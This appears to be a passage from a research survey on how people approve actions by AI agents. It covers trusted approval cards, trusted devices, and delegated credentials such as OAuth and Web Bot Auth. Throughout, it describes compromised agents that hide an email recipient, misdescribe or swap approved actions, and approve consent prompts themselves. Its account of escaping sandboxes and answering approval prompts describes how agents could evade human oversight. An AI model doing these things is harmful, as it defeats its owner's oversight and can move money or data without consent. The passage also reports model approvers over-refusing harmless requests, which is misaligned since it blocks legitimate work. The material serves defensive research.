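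The main idea of Agent Step-Up isn't new, as the researchers acknowledge. The SUDP protocol for letting agents use secrets also has a passkey sign a digest of the operation, and Microsoft has published a similar design without the signature. Agent Step-Up is more useful for measuring how much each part of such a design contributes.

### The hidden recipient

One published example shows why the source of the description matters. A user asks her agent to email a report to her boss. The agent has been compromised, and it prepares the email but adds a blind copy to another address. Its description of the action correctly gives the boss's address, the file and the subject, but omits the blind copy.

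The researchers showed this request to 15 language models acting as automated approvers. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's description, but refused it when they read the trusted card, whose title named both recipients. One model approved the first version because it matched the user's request "exactly", then refused the second because of the extra recipient.

The first decision was reasonable given the description the model had read, and a better model or a more careful person would have done no better with it.

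### How the approvals held up in tests

No people took part in the tests. In one set, simple programs stood in for the person, each using a rule for what that person would notice. The researchers ran 27,108 trials of scripted attacks and replayed 609 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures prompt injection against agents that call functions. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

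| What the agent does | Simulated approver | Weaker design | Agent Step-Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the action after approval | Misses some details | 100 (approval not tied to the action) | 0 |
| Describes the action falsely | Compares the card with the task | 54 (agent writes the card) | 3 |
| Describes the action falsely | Believes the agent's text if it is on the card | 54 (agent writes the card) | 54 |
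| Keeps sending new requests | Misses some details | 100 (no limit on requests) | 45–60 |

Binding each approval to one exact action gives the most dependable result, because it doesn't rely on the approver noticing anything. If the gateway runs only the stored action, the agent can't swap in a different one.

The drop from 54% to 3% is a best case, because the approver in that row compares the card with the one the user's task should have produced, and does so more reliably than any person could. The remaining 3% are all actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval. In the next row, the trusted card makes no difference because the approver reads only the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation lowers the figure to 5%, which suggests leaving it out unless it helps real people in a way these tests didn't measure.

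A card that shows only the payee and the amount, the details European rules require, let through 20% of attacks even when the agent described them honestly, compared with 6% for the full card. The AgentDojo tasks include a lot of email, where the damage may be in the text or in a second recipient. A rule written for payments doesn't transfer directly to other actions, so someone has to decide which details matter for each kind of action.

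The result for repeated requests is the least encouraging, because each request is another chance for the approver to make a mistake. Agent Step-Up allows one pending request per session, limits how often the agent can ask and locks it out after three refusals. Even so, if the approver wrongly approves a fraction p of bad requests, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − (1 − p)³, which is 49% if p is one in five and 14% if p is one in twenty. Stricter limits help, but they can't make up for an approver who often misses bad requests.

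Standing permissions carry a similar risk. If the owner ticks "allow similar" on a card, the gateway approves later requests that differ only in ways she has allowed, such as a smaller amount. The recipient must stay the same. One attack tried to use such a permission for a new recipient. Offering the option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero with the approver who misses some details. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% with a careless approver who sometimes says yes without reading, because one careless approval also covered later uses.

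### Language models as approvers

The other set of tests used the 15 language models, which came from nine companies and included Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro. They judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, some of which looked slightly odd. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's descriptions and 98% when they saw the trusted cards. The worst model with the cards caught 90%, compared with 52% for the best model without them.

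The gap partly reflects how the researchers built the test. Some of the false descriptions were identical, word for word, to the description of a harmless request, so no approver could have told them apart. The 30% therefore measures how much the agent's text gave away. The 98% is better evidence about the models, which usually notice a discrepancy when the card contains one. They did worst, catching 88% of attacks, when the agent had openly substituted a plausible value, such as a slightly different account number.

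The models never refused a harmless request when they read the agent's description, but refused 16% when they read the card. Most of these refusals were caused by placeholder text, which the researchers had put in the emails to avoid using real documents. The card showed this text, but the agent's description didn't. Of the 103 refusals, 88 mentioned the placeholder, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The placeholder can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every attack where the reasons for refusal mentioned the placeholder counted as missed.

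The models also varied widely. Gemini 4 Argon caught every attack with the card and refused no harmless requests, while GPT-6 Luna Pro caught every attack but refused 39% of the harmless requests.

These results support trusted rendering for automated approvers, at least on a small set of attacks that the researchers wrote themselves. The results don't show how often people would notice a second recipient on a phone screen. Yan's participants often approved unrequested actions that were described accurately, so real users would probably do worse than the simulated approver, which compared every detail. The scripted agent also used only one technique per attack, and an attacker who could adapt might find others.

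### Three published protocols

Companies have begun to publish protocols that contain parts of this design. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes signed records, called mandates, that prove to a merchant and a payment company what the user approved. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit checks whether an agent may make a particular tool call, as Microsoft's *Securing MCP* explains. Since June 2026, the toolkit has included a design for action-bound approvals. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to servers that offer tools and data. Its *Elicitation* (2026) sets out how a server can ask the user a question, either through a form in the application or by sending her to a web page.

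| Protocol | What the approval is tied to | Who writes what the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | One checkout, signed by the merchant | The merchant writes the checkout, the agent assembles the request, and non-AI software displays it |
| Microsoft's action-bound approvals | The whole action, through a digest | The product that uses the toolkit |
| MCP form | No particular action | The server that asks |
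| MCP web page | Whatever the page's operator decides | The page's operator |

In AP2, the merchant signs the checkout and the mandate contains a hash of the checkout, so a basket changed after approval would no longer match it. A "trusted surface", which must not use a language model, shows the checkout to the user and obtains her signature. In shops that use AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the platform must also verify the merchant's signature before showing her anything, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

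AP2 also allows purchases while the user is away. She signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs the purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment company check that the purchase stays within her limits. Signing limits is weaker than approving one exact action, but it suits a user who wants to buy printer paper whenever it drops below a certain price.

When Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's reference software, it rejected every attempt to get around the binding, but its sample approval card doesn't always distinguish one payee from another. A spending limit caps total spending only if the company using AP2 keeps count of earlier purchases. A valid mandate shows only that the user approved the checkout. The agent chose the contents, so she has to notice if it picked the wrong paper.

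The researchers judged Microsoft's design the strongest of the outside designs they tested. Its digest covers every detail of the action, each approval works only once, and a language model's opinion doesn't count as a person's approval. But the design leaves the display and any limit on repeated requests to the product built on it, and it doesn't have the approver sign the action.

MCP's form is meant for requesting information such as a username or a delivery date, and "accept" means that the user submitted the form. In the tests, the software passed the server's text on unchanged and didn't tie the answer to what the server did next, so a form is a poor way to approve a payment. The specification forbids servers from using forms to ask for passwords or payment details, and requires them to use the web page instead.

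With the web page, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open it. The application must first show her the full address, then open the page in a way that prevents the application and its model from reading it or seeing what she types. The server must check that the person who opens the page also made the original request. These rules bind the application that received the request, but a separate computer-use agent working on the same desktop may be able to read the page like any other window.

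### What a click at a position means

All these designs start from a request that specifies the action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function for sending email, with named fields for the recipient, subject and text. A computer-use agent often produces only a click at coordinates (x, y), without such fields. A digest of "click at (640, 412)" would bind the approval to a screen position, and the owner couldn't tell from a card displaying it what the click would do.

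The agent may also be able to bypass the gateway. Agent Step-Up would catch the hidden recipient if the agent had to send the email through a function. But an agent working in the user's logged-in webmail can fill in the same fields and click Send without the gateway ever receiving a request. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) raises the general problem that a click, a typed command or a call to another program can have the same effect. A policy that compares these in their raw form may miss differences that matter for security, or may work for only one interface.

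Something therefore has to translate the click into its effect. *Tactile* (2026) uses the names that programs give their buttons and fields, so an agent can press "Approve payment" instead of clicking a point. If a program doesn't supply usable names, the agent falls back on text recognised in the image or on coordinates. Even a usable name may not fully describe the effect, since "Approve payment" doesn't include who will be paid.

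Others check the target just before the click. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes a guard that separately examines the part of the screen under the proposed click and the agent's stated reason for clicking there. In *Secure-CUA* (2026), the runtime first accepts an action described by its meaning, then finds the target on a partly masked screenshot and checks it again immediately before clicking. Such checks can catch a click on the wrong button, but they still require a judgment about what the right button does.

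As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the Verifiable Action Card comes closer to trusted rendering for clicks. It reconstructs the action from what the browser is actually about to do, shows it in the browser's own interface, and checks it again when the action runs.

### CaMeL for computer use

Foerster and colleagues instead limit in advance what the agent can do. They adapt CaMeL, a 2025 design that separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted content. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a complete program before anything appears on the screen. A second model then reads the screen and supplies information the program needs, such as where a button is or whether a cookie banner is in the way. Ordinary code runs the program and uses this information to choose between branches the planner has already written. Text planted on a page can't add a step,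 because the planner never sees it.

Planning is difficult because the planner has to anticipate everything that might appear. Plans averaged about 5 calls and 4 branches for the function-calling tasks in AgentDojo, but 41 calls and 40 branches for computer use, where about half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran. The researchers got better plans by instructing the planner to look at the screen, check for what it expected to find and only then act. On 60 tasks, this raised the number solved within three attempts from 11 to 35.

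The design still lowers performance a lot. The researchers took 109 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of computer use, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the restriction. With the restriction, it completed 28% of them using one plan, and 57% when a task counted as solved if any of five plans worked. Someone who wants an invoice paid can't run five plans and keep the one that worked. But the results depended mostly on the planner, and all the planners dated from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

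A fixed plan also doesn't stop an attacker from misleading the model that reads the screen. In an attack the researchers call branch steering, false content on a page leads the program into a branch that the attacker prefers. The plan does limit the attacker to steps it already contains, but a plan for paying invoices contains a payment. The researchers' attacks got past both extra checks they tried, one that compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code and one that asked a second model.

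In principle, the owner could approve such a plan before it runs, and it would be easier to tie an approval to the plan than to a series of unpredictable clicks. But the average plan is 213 lines long, and it might contain a step like "find the Approve payment button and click it" without giving the payee or the amount. Foerster and colleagues leave translating coordinates into meaning to future work.

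For a bank payment, someone else can do that translation. A click on "Approve payment" makes the browser send the bank a request with an account number and an amount. The bank can link its code to those details without knowing whether a person or an agent clicked. An email provider knows every recipient of an email, including the hidden ones, and could ask the user about an unfamiliar address before sending the message, though no rule like the European Commission's requires this. Both the bank and the email provider have to ask the user somewhere the agent can't answer.

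## Approvals given on a device the agent cannot operate

Asking for approval on a second device, such as the owner's phone, only helps if the agent can't read that device's messages, answer for it or register a substitute in its place. Breckenridge and colleagues, who ran the experiment with Circle's wallets, also worked out what a device must do for its approvals to be reliable, and which existing devices do it.

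### A person, a service and the computer between them

Their model starts with a person, a service such as her bank, and the computer she uses to reach it. An agent controls the computer completely. It sees everything the bank sends and everything she types, and can alter, invent or drop messages in both directions. The bank is honest and carries out exactly what she approved. The agent has no hands, so it can't press a physical button or touch a fingerprint sensor.

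This view is pessimistic, but agents have already escaped from misconfigured sandboxes, and language models can find previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers.

An approval protocol needs two properties in this setting. Completeness means that if the user approves a payment and nobody interferes, the bank accepts the approval. Approval-binding means that the bank accepts an approval only for a payment the user saw and agreed to, whatever the agent does. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a bank could satisfy completeness by accepting everything or approval-binding by refusing everything.

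Breckenridge and colleagues proved that if an agent can intercept a bank's messages to an account owner and simulate her replies, no protocol can both accept her real approvals and reject the agent's imitations. The owner approves a payment by following some procedure, such as reading a request and clicking a button. The agent can simulate an owner who follows the same procedure, send the bank's messages to the simulation instead of to her, and have the simulation approve the payment. The bank then receives exactly what it would receive if she had agreed, so if it accepts her real approvals, it must also accept the imitation, even if she never saw the request.

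A larger warning or a second question doesn't help, because the simulated owner can respond to those too. A password doesn't help either. In the model, the real owner and the bank start with no shared secret, so she would have to set the password through the same computer, where the agent could read it.

The result applies once the agent controls everything between the user and the service. Until then, a prompt on the user's computer can still help. For example, an agent with ordinary rights on Windows can't click a prompt on the secure desktop. But the result means that such a prompt protects the user only as long as the agent stays within those rights.

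### What a trusted device has to do

Suppose the owner also has a device that the agent doesn't control and that can keep secrets and sign messages. Whether it helps depends on its connections to her and to the bank. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that a protocol with both properties exists if and only if the device meets two conditions:

- **Between the person and the device**, the device can show her something the agent can't read, or receive something from her that the agent can't forge.
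- **Between the device and the service**, the service can send the device something the agent can't read, or receive something from the device that the agent can't forge.

Write P for the person, D for the device and S for the service. Let conf(X→Y) mean that the agent can't read what X sends to Y, and auth(X→Y) that the agent can't forge or alter it. The requirement is then

[conf(D→P) or auth(P→D)] and [conf(S→D) or auth(D→S)].

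If the agent can read what the device shows its owner and fake what she would enter, it can impersonate her. It can also impersonate the device if it creates its own signing key and the bank records that key as hers.

The proof that the conditions are sufficient also shows how approval could work. If the agent can't forge the user's input to the device, she enters the payment there herself and the device signs it. If the agent can't read the device's display, the device can show her the payment with a fresh random code, which she types into her computer. The agent sees the code as she types it, but the device accepts it only for the payment shown with it, so she can safely use a keyboard that the agent controls.

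The agent can't forge a button press, but a press shows only that the user approved something, not what she approved. If the agent controls the description she reads, it can show her one payment while the device signs another. A button therefore meets the condition only if the device also has a display that the agent can't alter or imitate.

Most suitable devices rely on attestation for their connection to the bank. The manufacturer signs a statement that a particular key was created inside a genuine device, and the bank checks the signature. Without that statement, the bank can't distinguish the device's key from one the agent made.

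### How existing devices compare

Breckenridge and colleagues graded several devices by what the service can verify, so the grades are strict. An owner who never opens her email on the agent's computer may well keep her emailed codes from the agent, but the bank cannot tell whether she has opened her email there.

| Method | Person and device | Device and service | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text | Fails | Fails | None |
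| Authenticator app code | Fails | Fails | None |
| Push approval with a biometric check | Meets | Fails | None |
| Security key without a screen | Fails | Meets | None |
| Ledger wallet, key from a recovery phrase | Meets | Meets if the user keeps the phrase secret | Weak |
| Ledger wallet, key that can't leave it | Meets | Meets | Strong |
| Wultra Talisman token | Meets | Meets | Strong |
| Countersign phone app | Meets | Meets | Strong |

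An emailed code does not keep the approval out of the agent's reach, because the agent may be able to read the email and the owner types the code into the agent's computer. The service also cannot verify that the approval came from a separate device, because an inbox has no key of its own that a manufacturer could certify.

A bank can verify that a customer's security key is genuine, but if the key has no screen, the customer has to rely on the computer to tell her what she is approving. A push app avoids this by showing her the request on her phone, but the bank can't verify that the cryptographic key it relies on for the approval belongs to that phone.

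The push result is for Duo Mobile, which lets a service request approval for any action. Duo's software isn't public, so the researchers assumed in its favor that it signs what it displays. They also assumed that the bank requires a fingerprint or face check and turns off fallbacks such as texted codes. A bank that trusts Duo to check phones properly might do better, at least on Android, but it would still receive only "allow" or "deny", with no proof that it could show anyone else.

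Hardware wallets meet both conditions because they have their own screens and buttons. Ledger sells its wallets to people who hold cryptocurrency, and a bank could use one this way only if someone wrote a special app, so the table describes what the hardware could support. The Wultra Talisman is a USB token that banks and other businesses give their customers. It works through the passkey standard, but it shows the action on its own screen and signs only after the customer enters a PIN on its keypad. Apart from these wallets, this token and their own app, the researchers found no products that meet both conditions, though they don't claim to have checked every product.

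### Users who want to hand over their approvals

A strong guarantee holds even if the user tries to pass her approvals to the agent, while a weak one holds only if she doesn't try.

The technical difference can be small, as the two Ledger rows show. Cryptocurrency owners usually want a recovery phrase, a list of words that can rebuild their keys if the wallet breaks. An owner could also give that phrase to her agent, which could then produce the same signatures as the wallet. The same hardware can instead hold a key that can't leave it, so the owner couldn't give that key to her agent.

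Even a strong guarantee doesn't ensure that the owner reads what she approves. A determined owner could attach a mechanical finger to her device, though she would struggle to claim afterwards that she didn't know about it. She could also have another person approve requests on the device, unless it checks her fingerprint or face every time.

A service might refuse to let a user delegate her approval mainly because other people rely on it. Suppose her bank refunds payments that an agent made without permission. With a weak guarantee, she could give the agent her key, regret a payment and blame the agent, and the bank couldn't tell whether she was lying. When she asks her accountant to co-sign large payments, she likewise wants to know that the accountant didn't leave the job to another agent. Regulators have a similar interest. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires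 human oversight without specifying what would prove it.

Preventing even the owner from extracting a key also protects honest users, because a persuasive or compromised agent can't talk them into revealing it, as it might with a recovery phrase.

One objection to compulsory fingerprint approval is that the user is spending her own money. If she wants her agent to buy printer paper while she is on a train, the fingerprint gives her nothing she values. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and warns that they will approve them by reflex. Strong approvals would then provide excellent evidence that a user tapped, even if she hadn't thought about the request, and that evidence would count against her. Some disabled users would also need another way to approve, because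 they can't use a fingerprint or face sensor.

Much of this disagreement would disappear if the user could delegate openly. South argues that an agent should prove what its user has authorised it to do while remaining distinguishable from her. The user could then approve a spending limit once, as in AP2, and let the agent spend within it under the agent's own name. Services could require strong approval only for changes to the limit and for actions where someone else depends on the user's personal decision. Breckenridge and colleagues recommend this kind of protection for changes to the spending caps on Circle's wallets.

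### The Countersign prototype

Countersign, which Breckenridge and colleagues built to test their theory, uses an ordinary phone as the trusted device. The app shows the owner the text of a request. If she agrees, she presents her fingerprint or face, and a key in the phone's secure hardware signs the exact text on the screen. The core logic is about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each phone app.

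When a customer registers her phone, the bank needs evidence that the app is genuine and runs on an unmodified operating system, and that secure hardware created the key and won't release it. On Android, Google confirms that the phone is a certified model with an unmodified system and that the app matches the version in Google's store. A separate certificate shows where the key is stored and that every use requires a biometric check.

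Apple vouches for the app and the device, but not for the operating system, so the bank has to assume that nobody has jailbroken the phone (removed Apple's restrictions on its software). The keys that Apple certifies also can't require a face or fingerprint check for each use. Countersign works around this by creating a second key that does require one and signing it with the certified key.

| | Android | iPhone |
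|---|---|---|
| Can the service check the operating system? | Yes | No |
| What enforces the certified biometric rule? | Secure hardware | The app's own set-up of a further key |
| Can another app draw over the request? | Countersign blocks this and checks for it | iOS doesn't allow it |
| How far back could an unnoticed compromise go? | To the last restart | To registration |

The last row matters because attestation reflects the phone's state at only one moment. On Android, Countersign requests a new verdict from Google with each approval, but the phone checks its system software only when it starts up. iPhones have no equivalent later check.

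Both versions share a more basic weakness. The secure hardware can check that a finger matched, but not what the screen showed. It relies on the app and the operating system to show the owner the request that her key will sign. If an attacker took over the phone's operating system, the owner might read "$200" while the phone used her key to sign a request for $2,000.

Every guarantee also depends on Google or Apple. If their servers are down, nobody can register a phone. A hardware wallet depends on its manufacturer too, but only when first set up. Someone who has replaced Android with another operating system would probably fail Google's check, however careful she is. Device tokens shut much the same people out of websites.

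The prototype has no way to recover a lost key. The owner can't keep her own copy, because she could then give it to an agent, so if she loses her phone she has to register again or restore an encrypted copy through a similar procedure. Either way, someone has to verify that she is the customer. If the bank accepts an emailed code as proof, an attacker with access to her inbox could register his own phone, which would pass attestation because it is a genuine device.

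### Android Protected Confirmation

Google once offered a confirmation screen that didn't depend on the operating system. Android Protected Confirmation, introduced with Android 9 in 2018, ran in the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the phone that Android can't alter. According to Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, the user's approval remained reliable even if an attacker had compromised the kernel, the core of Android. One intended use was controlling insulin pumps by phone (Android Developers Blog, 2018).

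The isolated part drew the request, received the answer and arranged for a key to sign the message. Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* describes the signature as strong evidence that the user saw the statement and agreed to it. Countersign's signature is equally strong evidence only if the operating system can be trusted. Protected Confirmation didn't keep the message secret, but an agent that can read the request still can't change or answer it.

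In the Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation*, Google required phone makers to guard against several tricks that make ordinary prompts unreliable. The confirmation request had to ignore all input for at least a second after it appeared, so that a tap meant for something else wouldn't count. The phone had to cancel the transaction if the message didn't fit on the screen. Notifications could not cover the request, and screen-sharing software could neither show it nor answer it.

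Google later deprecated the feature. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of Google's explanation, gives maintenance work and low use as the reasons. Each phone maker had to maintain its own screen software in the isolated environment and could not share a common version. Few app developers used the feature, because Android had more widespread ways to check a user's intent, such as keys that require a fingerprint. Google conceded that these are "less secure than Trusted UI", its name for the protected screen.

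The two reasons probably reinforced each other. Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una protección de Android para las transacciones* (2024) reported that the feature had barely spread beyond Google's own Pixel phones, so an app relying on it would have shut out most Android users. The case for the feature is stronger now than in 2018, because people deliberately install software that reads the screen and taps on it. Breckenridge and colleagues urge Google and Apple to provide a protected screen of this kind, along with certified keys that require a biometric check on every use.

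### A standard way to ask on another device

A service also needs a way to send the approval prompt to the other device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), usually shortened to CIBA, defines a standard for this. It was designed for cases like call centres, bank counters and payment terminals, where one party starts a request and the customer approves it on her own phone.

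The requesting program contacts an identity provider, a company that checks who users are, and names the user whose approval it needs. The provider returns a reference number and contacts the user on her phone. If she agrees, the program receives a token that lets it go ahead. None of this has to pass through her browser, so the agent has no login page to fill in.

CIBA lets the program supply a short message that appears on both devices, so the user can check that she is approving the request she started. This helps less with an agent, because she may not be looking at the computer when the agent makes a request. The provider can also require a secret code from the user before sending her a request, which would limit unwanted prompts as long as the agent doesn't know the code.

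The standard lets the provider decide how to authenticate the user, so a service can follow CIBA and still use a device that fails the conditions above. The program also receives a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, instead of the user's signature on the payment. Kodathala and colleagues add that the details the user reads come from the program that made the request. If an agent can influence that program, the user's device may accurately display a misleading description.

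Auth0's *Asynchronous authorization* offers CIBA for AI agents. The request can include optional structured details, so that the user reads "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp" instead of a general question. By default, Auth0 sends the request to an app on the user's phone. Developers who pay extra can turn on email, where a link opens the approval in a browser. If the user's inbox is open on the agent's computer, the request then arrives on the same computer the agent operates, which CIBA was supposed to avoid. Auth0 recommends the phone app as more secure.

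### Why a second device made no difference in one set of tests

The tests of Agent Step-Up seem to contradict this. Kodathala and colleagues compared the full system, which uses a phone and passkey, with a version that showed the same trusted description on the agent's own computer, without a phone or signature. The results matched in 137 of 140 cases from the scripted attacks and in every AgentDojo benchmark case. The three exceptions came from the "allow similar" option, which the version without a phone didn't offer.

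The two papers assume different attackers. In the Agent Step-Up tests, the agent could make any request and describe it falsely, but it never took over the computer's display or answered the trusted prompt. That prompt already had a screen the agent couldn't alter and a button it couldn't press, so a phone offered no extra protection. Breckenridge and colleagues assume an agent that can take over the display and answer the prompt. Their theorem also allows the trusted device to be secure hardware inside the computer, provided the agent can't operate it.

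Kodathala and colleagues report the comparison as a negative result. They conclude only that a second device is worth using when an attacker may compromise the agent's computer, or when someone will later need proof of the approval. A prompt from the operating system may be enough for an agent that works only inside one browser. The argument for a phone is much stronger if the agent controls the whole desktop and can run commands there. Neither paper tested whether people read requests more carefully on a separate device.

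A phone is also a separate device only while the agent isn't operating it. Gemini and the Doubao assistant already operate apps on phones, and either could be running on the phone that receives the bank's approval request. Countersign's biometric check should stop such an agent from approving the request. But Countersign relies on the phone's operating system to display the request accurately, and when a manufacturer builds in an assistant, as ZTE did with Doubao, the assistant is part of that system. An owner who uses a built-in assistant would need a separate token, or a protected screen like the one Google discontinued.

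## Separate identities and limited authority for agents

Few people want to use a second device to approve every action their agent takes. The owner of the small firm could instead decide in advance what her agent may do and have each service refuse everything else. But a service can apply these limits only if it can tell the agent's requests from hers.

### Impersonation and delegation

When an agent works in its user's logged-in browser, the service receives the user's session cookie and nothing that identifies the agent. South calls this impersonation. With delegation, the agent instead has its own credential, which names both the agent and the user it works for. Windows similarly separates the agent from the user when it runs an agent under its own account.

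Suppose the owner uses an online accounting service. She wants her agent to read invoices there but never to change a supplier's bank details.

| | The agent uses her session | The agent has its own credential |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Anything she can do | Only what she granted |
| How she cuts it off | She ends her own session, and changes her password if the agent has it | She cancels the agent's credential and keeps hers |
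| What the service's log shows | Her name | Both names |

If an agent uses an employee's login to change a supplier's bank details, the log records the change as hers. If the agent has its own identity, the log records that the agent made the change under her authority, but not whether she asked for it.

A separate credential is of little use if it permits too much. *Agent Authenticator* recounts a 2025 incident on GitHub, where a planted message in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish what it found. The agent's credential covered every project the user could reach.

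### One delegated request, step by step

OAuth is the common standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. Most people know it from screens that ask whether an app may read their calendar. With an extension proposed for agents, a request to the accounting service would go like this:

1. The agent product creates a random secret v and sends the owner's browser to the service's authorisation server, which issues credentials. The request names the product, the particular agent and the access it wants, and includes a hash of v.
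2. The owner logs in. The server shows her which agent is asking and what for, and she agrees.
3. The server sends the browser back to the product with a code that works once.
4. The product returns the code together with v, and the agent proves its own identity. Someone who intercepted the code couldn't use it without v.
5. The server issues an access token, a piece of signed data that names the owner as the subject and the agent as the actor. The token also lists the permitted actions and an expiry time.
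6. The agent sends the token with each request. The service returns the invoices but rejects any attempt to change bank details, even if an attacker's planted text has persuaded the agent to try.

Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels, such as "read invoices". An extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more precise permissions, such as paying a certain amount to a certain payee. Another, DPoP, ties the agent's access token to a key the agent holds, so that nobody without the key can use the token.

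An agent may also pass part of its task to a second agent. It can exchange its token for a narrower one, so that each agent in the chain is allowed only actions that the one before it was allowed, and none that the owner didn't allow. The accounting service then has to verify the whole chain back to the owner.

Cancelling access can take longer than the owner expects. Many services check a token's signature and expiry without contacting the server that issued it, so a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" where agents have handed narrower tokens to other agents without contacting the server. Short expiry times and a cap on how many operations a token permits limit the damage.

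The second step is probably the weakest point for a computer-use agent. The consent screen is a web page, so an agent that shares the owner's logged-in browser may be able to click "Allow" itself. The agent would then hold a properly limited credential with a record of consent that the owner never gave. The server can prevent this by asking for her consent on a device the agent can't operate.

### Websites that accept only a human login

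OAuth works for programming interfaces, through which one program sends structured requests to another. Many websites offer outside programs no such interface, only pages, forms and a login designed for people. Each session cookie identifies only one user. These sites can't accept a token that names two parties, and they usually can't let a session read invoices without also letting it edit supplier details.

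Computer-use agents are also most useful on these websites. A clinic that could send its data straight to an insurer's systems wouldn't need an agent to fill in the insurer's web forms. South notes that these agents bypass the controls built into programming interfaces, and that a service can hardly distinguish their actions from the user's.

A token with limited permissions doesn't confine an agent that can also use a browser where its owner is logged in. If the owner gives her agent read-only access through an accounting service's API but stays logged in to the service's website on the same computer, the agent can open the website and change the bank details there.

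The nearest substitute for a dedicated agent identity is a second login. Many business services let an account owner add an employee with restricted rights, and the owner could create such a user for an agent. The site would then enforce those limits on its ordinary pages and log the agent's actions under a separate name. This works only if the agent is kept out of the owner's own session. Some services also require each login to belong to a named person, and consumer accounts often don't allow a second user.

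### What a Web Bot Auth signature proves

Web Bot Auth is a way for an agent to identify itself to an ordinary website. The agent's provider keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address, and the website fetches the public key to check the signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Leaving out some details, the signature is

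σ = Sign(sk, site ‖ key address ‖ time created ‖ time of expiry),

where sk is the provider's private key and site is the name of the website that receives the request.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a particular address signed a message for a particular website. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They leave delegation out of the protocol.

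If the owner's agent orders printer paper, the shop can learn from the signature which company's agent it is. But that company signs for all its users, so a thief who runs the same agent on a stolen account produces an equally valid signature. The minimum signature also doesn't cover the order. Anyone who captures it can attach it to other requests to the same shop until it expires, and the draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Providers can limit the signature to a single page. They can also sign the contents of a form, where the quantity and delivery address would normally be, but the draft doesn't require this. Even a signature over the complete order would show only that the agent sent the order, which the owner may never have seen.

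Elimelech's *web-bot-auth* (2026) reports that by March OpenAI was signing requests from its Operator agent and Google was experimenting with signatures for its own. Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel could already check these signatures. NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes* notes that Google still signs only part of its automated traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, made the signing protocol an official working-group draft on 1 September, according to the document history of its *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The text may still change.

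Visa, Mastercard and American Express have worked with Cloudflare to build Web Bot Auth into their schemes for shopping agents. Web Bot Auth helps a merchant recognise an agent, but proving that the customer approved a particular payment requires something more, such as the signed mandates in AP2.

Identifying agents can also reduce their users' privacy. South warns that the records that make an agent accountable could let companies track its user from site to site. The working group's July agenda (IETF, 2026) included a proposal for authenticating bots anonymously.

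### The Agent Authenticator proposal

*Agent Authenticator*, a November 2026 paper by an independent researcher, describes how an agent could have something close to its own passkey. The proposal is meant for coding agents, which mostly use a developer's existing tokens. These tokens are often stored in files that the agent and any malware on the computer can read.

In the design, a separate program called the authenticator holds a different key for each service in the computer's secure hardware. The agent can ask for a signature but can't copy a key. The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so the agent can't choose it. A fake site would get no usable signature, for the same reason that passkeys resist phishing.

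A new key doesn't work until the user signs a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. She reads it in plain language and signs it with her ordinary passkey, with the mandate's hash as the challenge. After that, the authenticator signs routine requests by itself and refuses those outside the mandate. For an action that needs fresh approval, such as publishing software, it sends a description to her phone, and she signs that one action with her passkey.

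Each signature carries two flags. One records whether the request falls within the mandate, and the other records whether a person approved this specific action. A service can therefore distinguish a user's permission for a kind of action from her approval of a particular one, which it can't do from a click or a session cookie.

The author has not built a full version or measured how well people would review the mandates, and the security analysis is informal. The authenticator must identify the program requesting a signature, but most desktop systems offer only a software check, which someone with administrator rights can defeat. As in Agent Step-Up, the user has to trust the screen that shows her what her passkey is signing. The design covers only services that accept its signatures or the tokens obtained with them, so a computer-use agent in a logged-in browser would get around it.

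### Published standards, drafts and projects

The older parts of OAuth are finished standards, while most of the parts specific to agents are not.

| Part | What it adds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Tokens that name user and agent, and narrower tokens for other agents | Published in 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Exact details of what the user permits | Published in 2023 |
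| DPoP | A token that works only with the agent's key | Published in 2023 |
| Shared Signals Framework | A way to tell other services that access has ended | Final since 2025 |
| OAuth extension for agents | A consent step that names the agent | Proposal |
| Web Bot Auth | Signed requests to ordinary websites | Draft, in partial use |
| Agent Authenticator | Hardware keys and mandates signed by people | Design only |

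A published standard may still have few users. *Agent Authenticator* cites Astrix Security's analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that offer tools to agents through MCP. Of these, 88% needed credentials. Only 8.5% used OAuth, while 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, which usually stay valid until someone replaces them.

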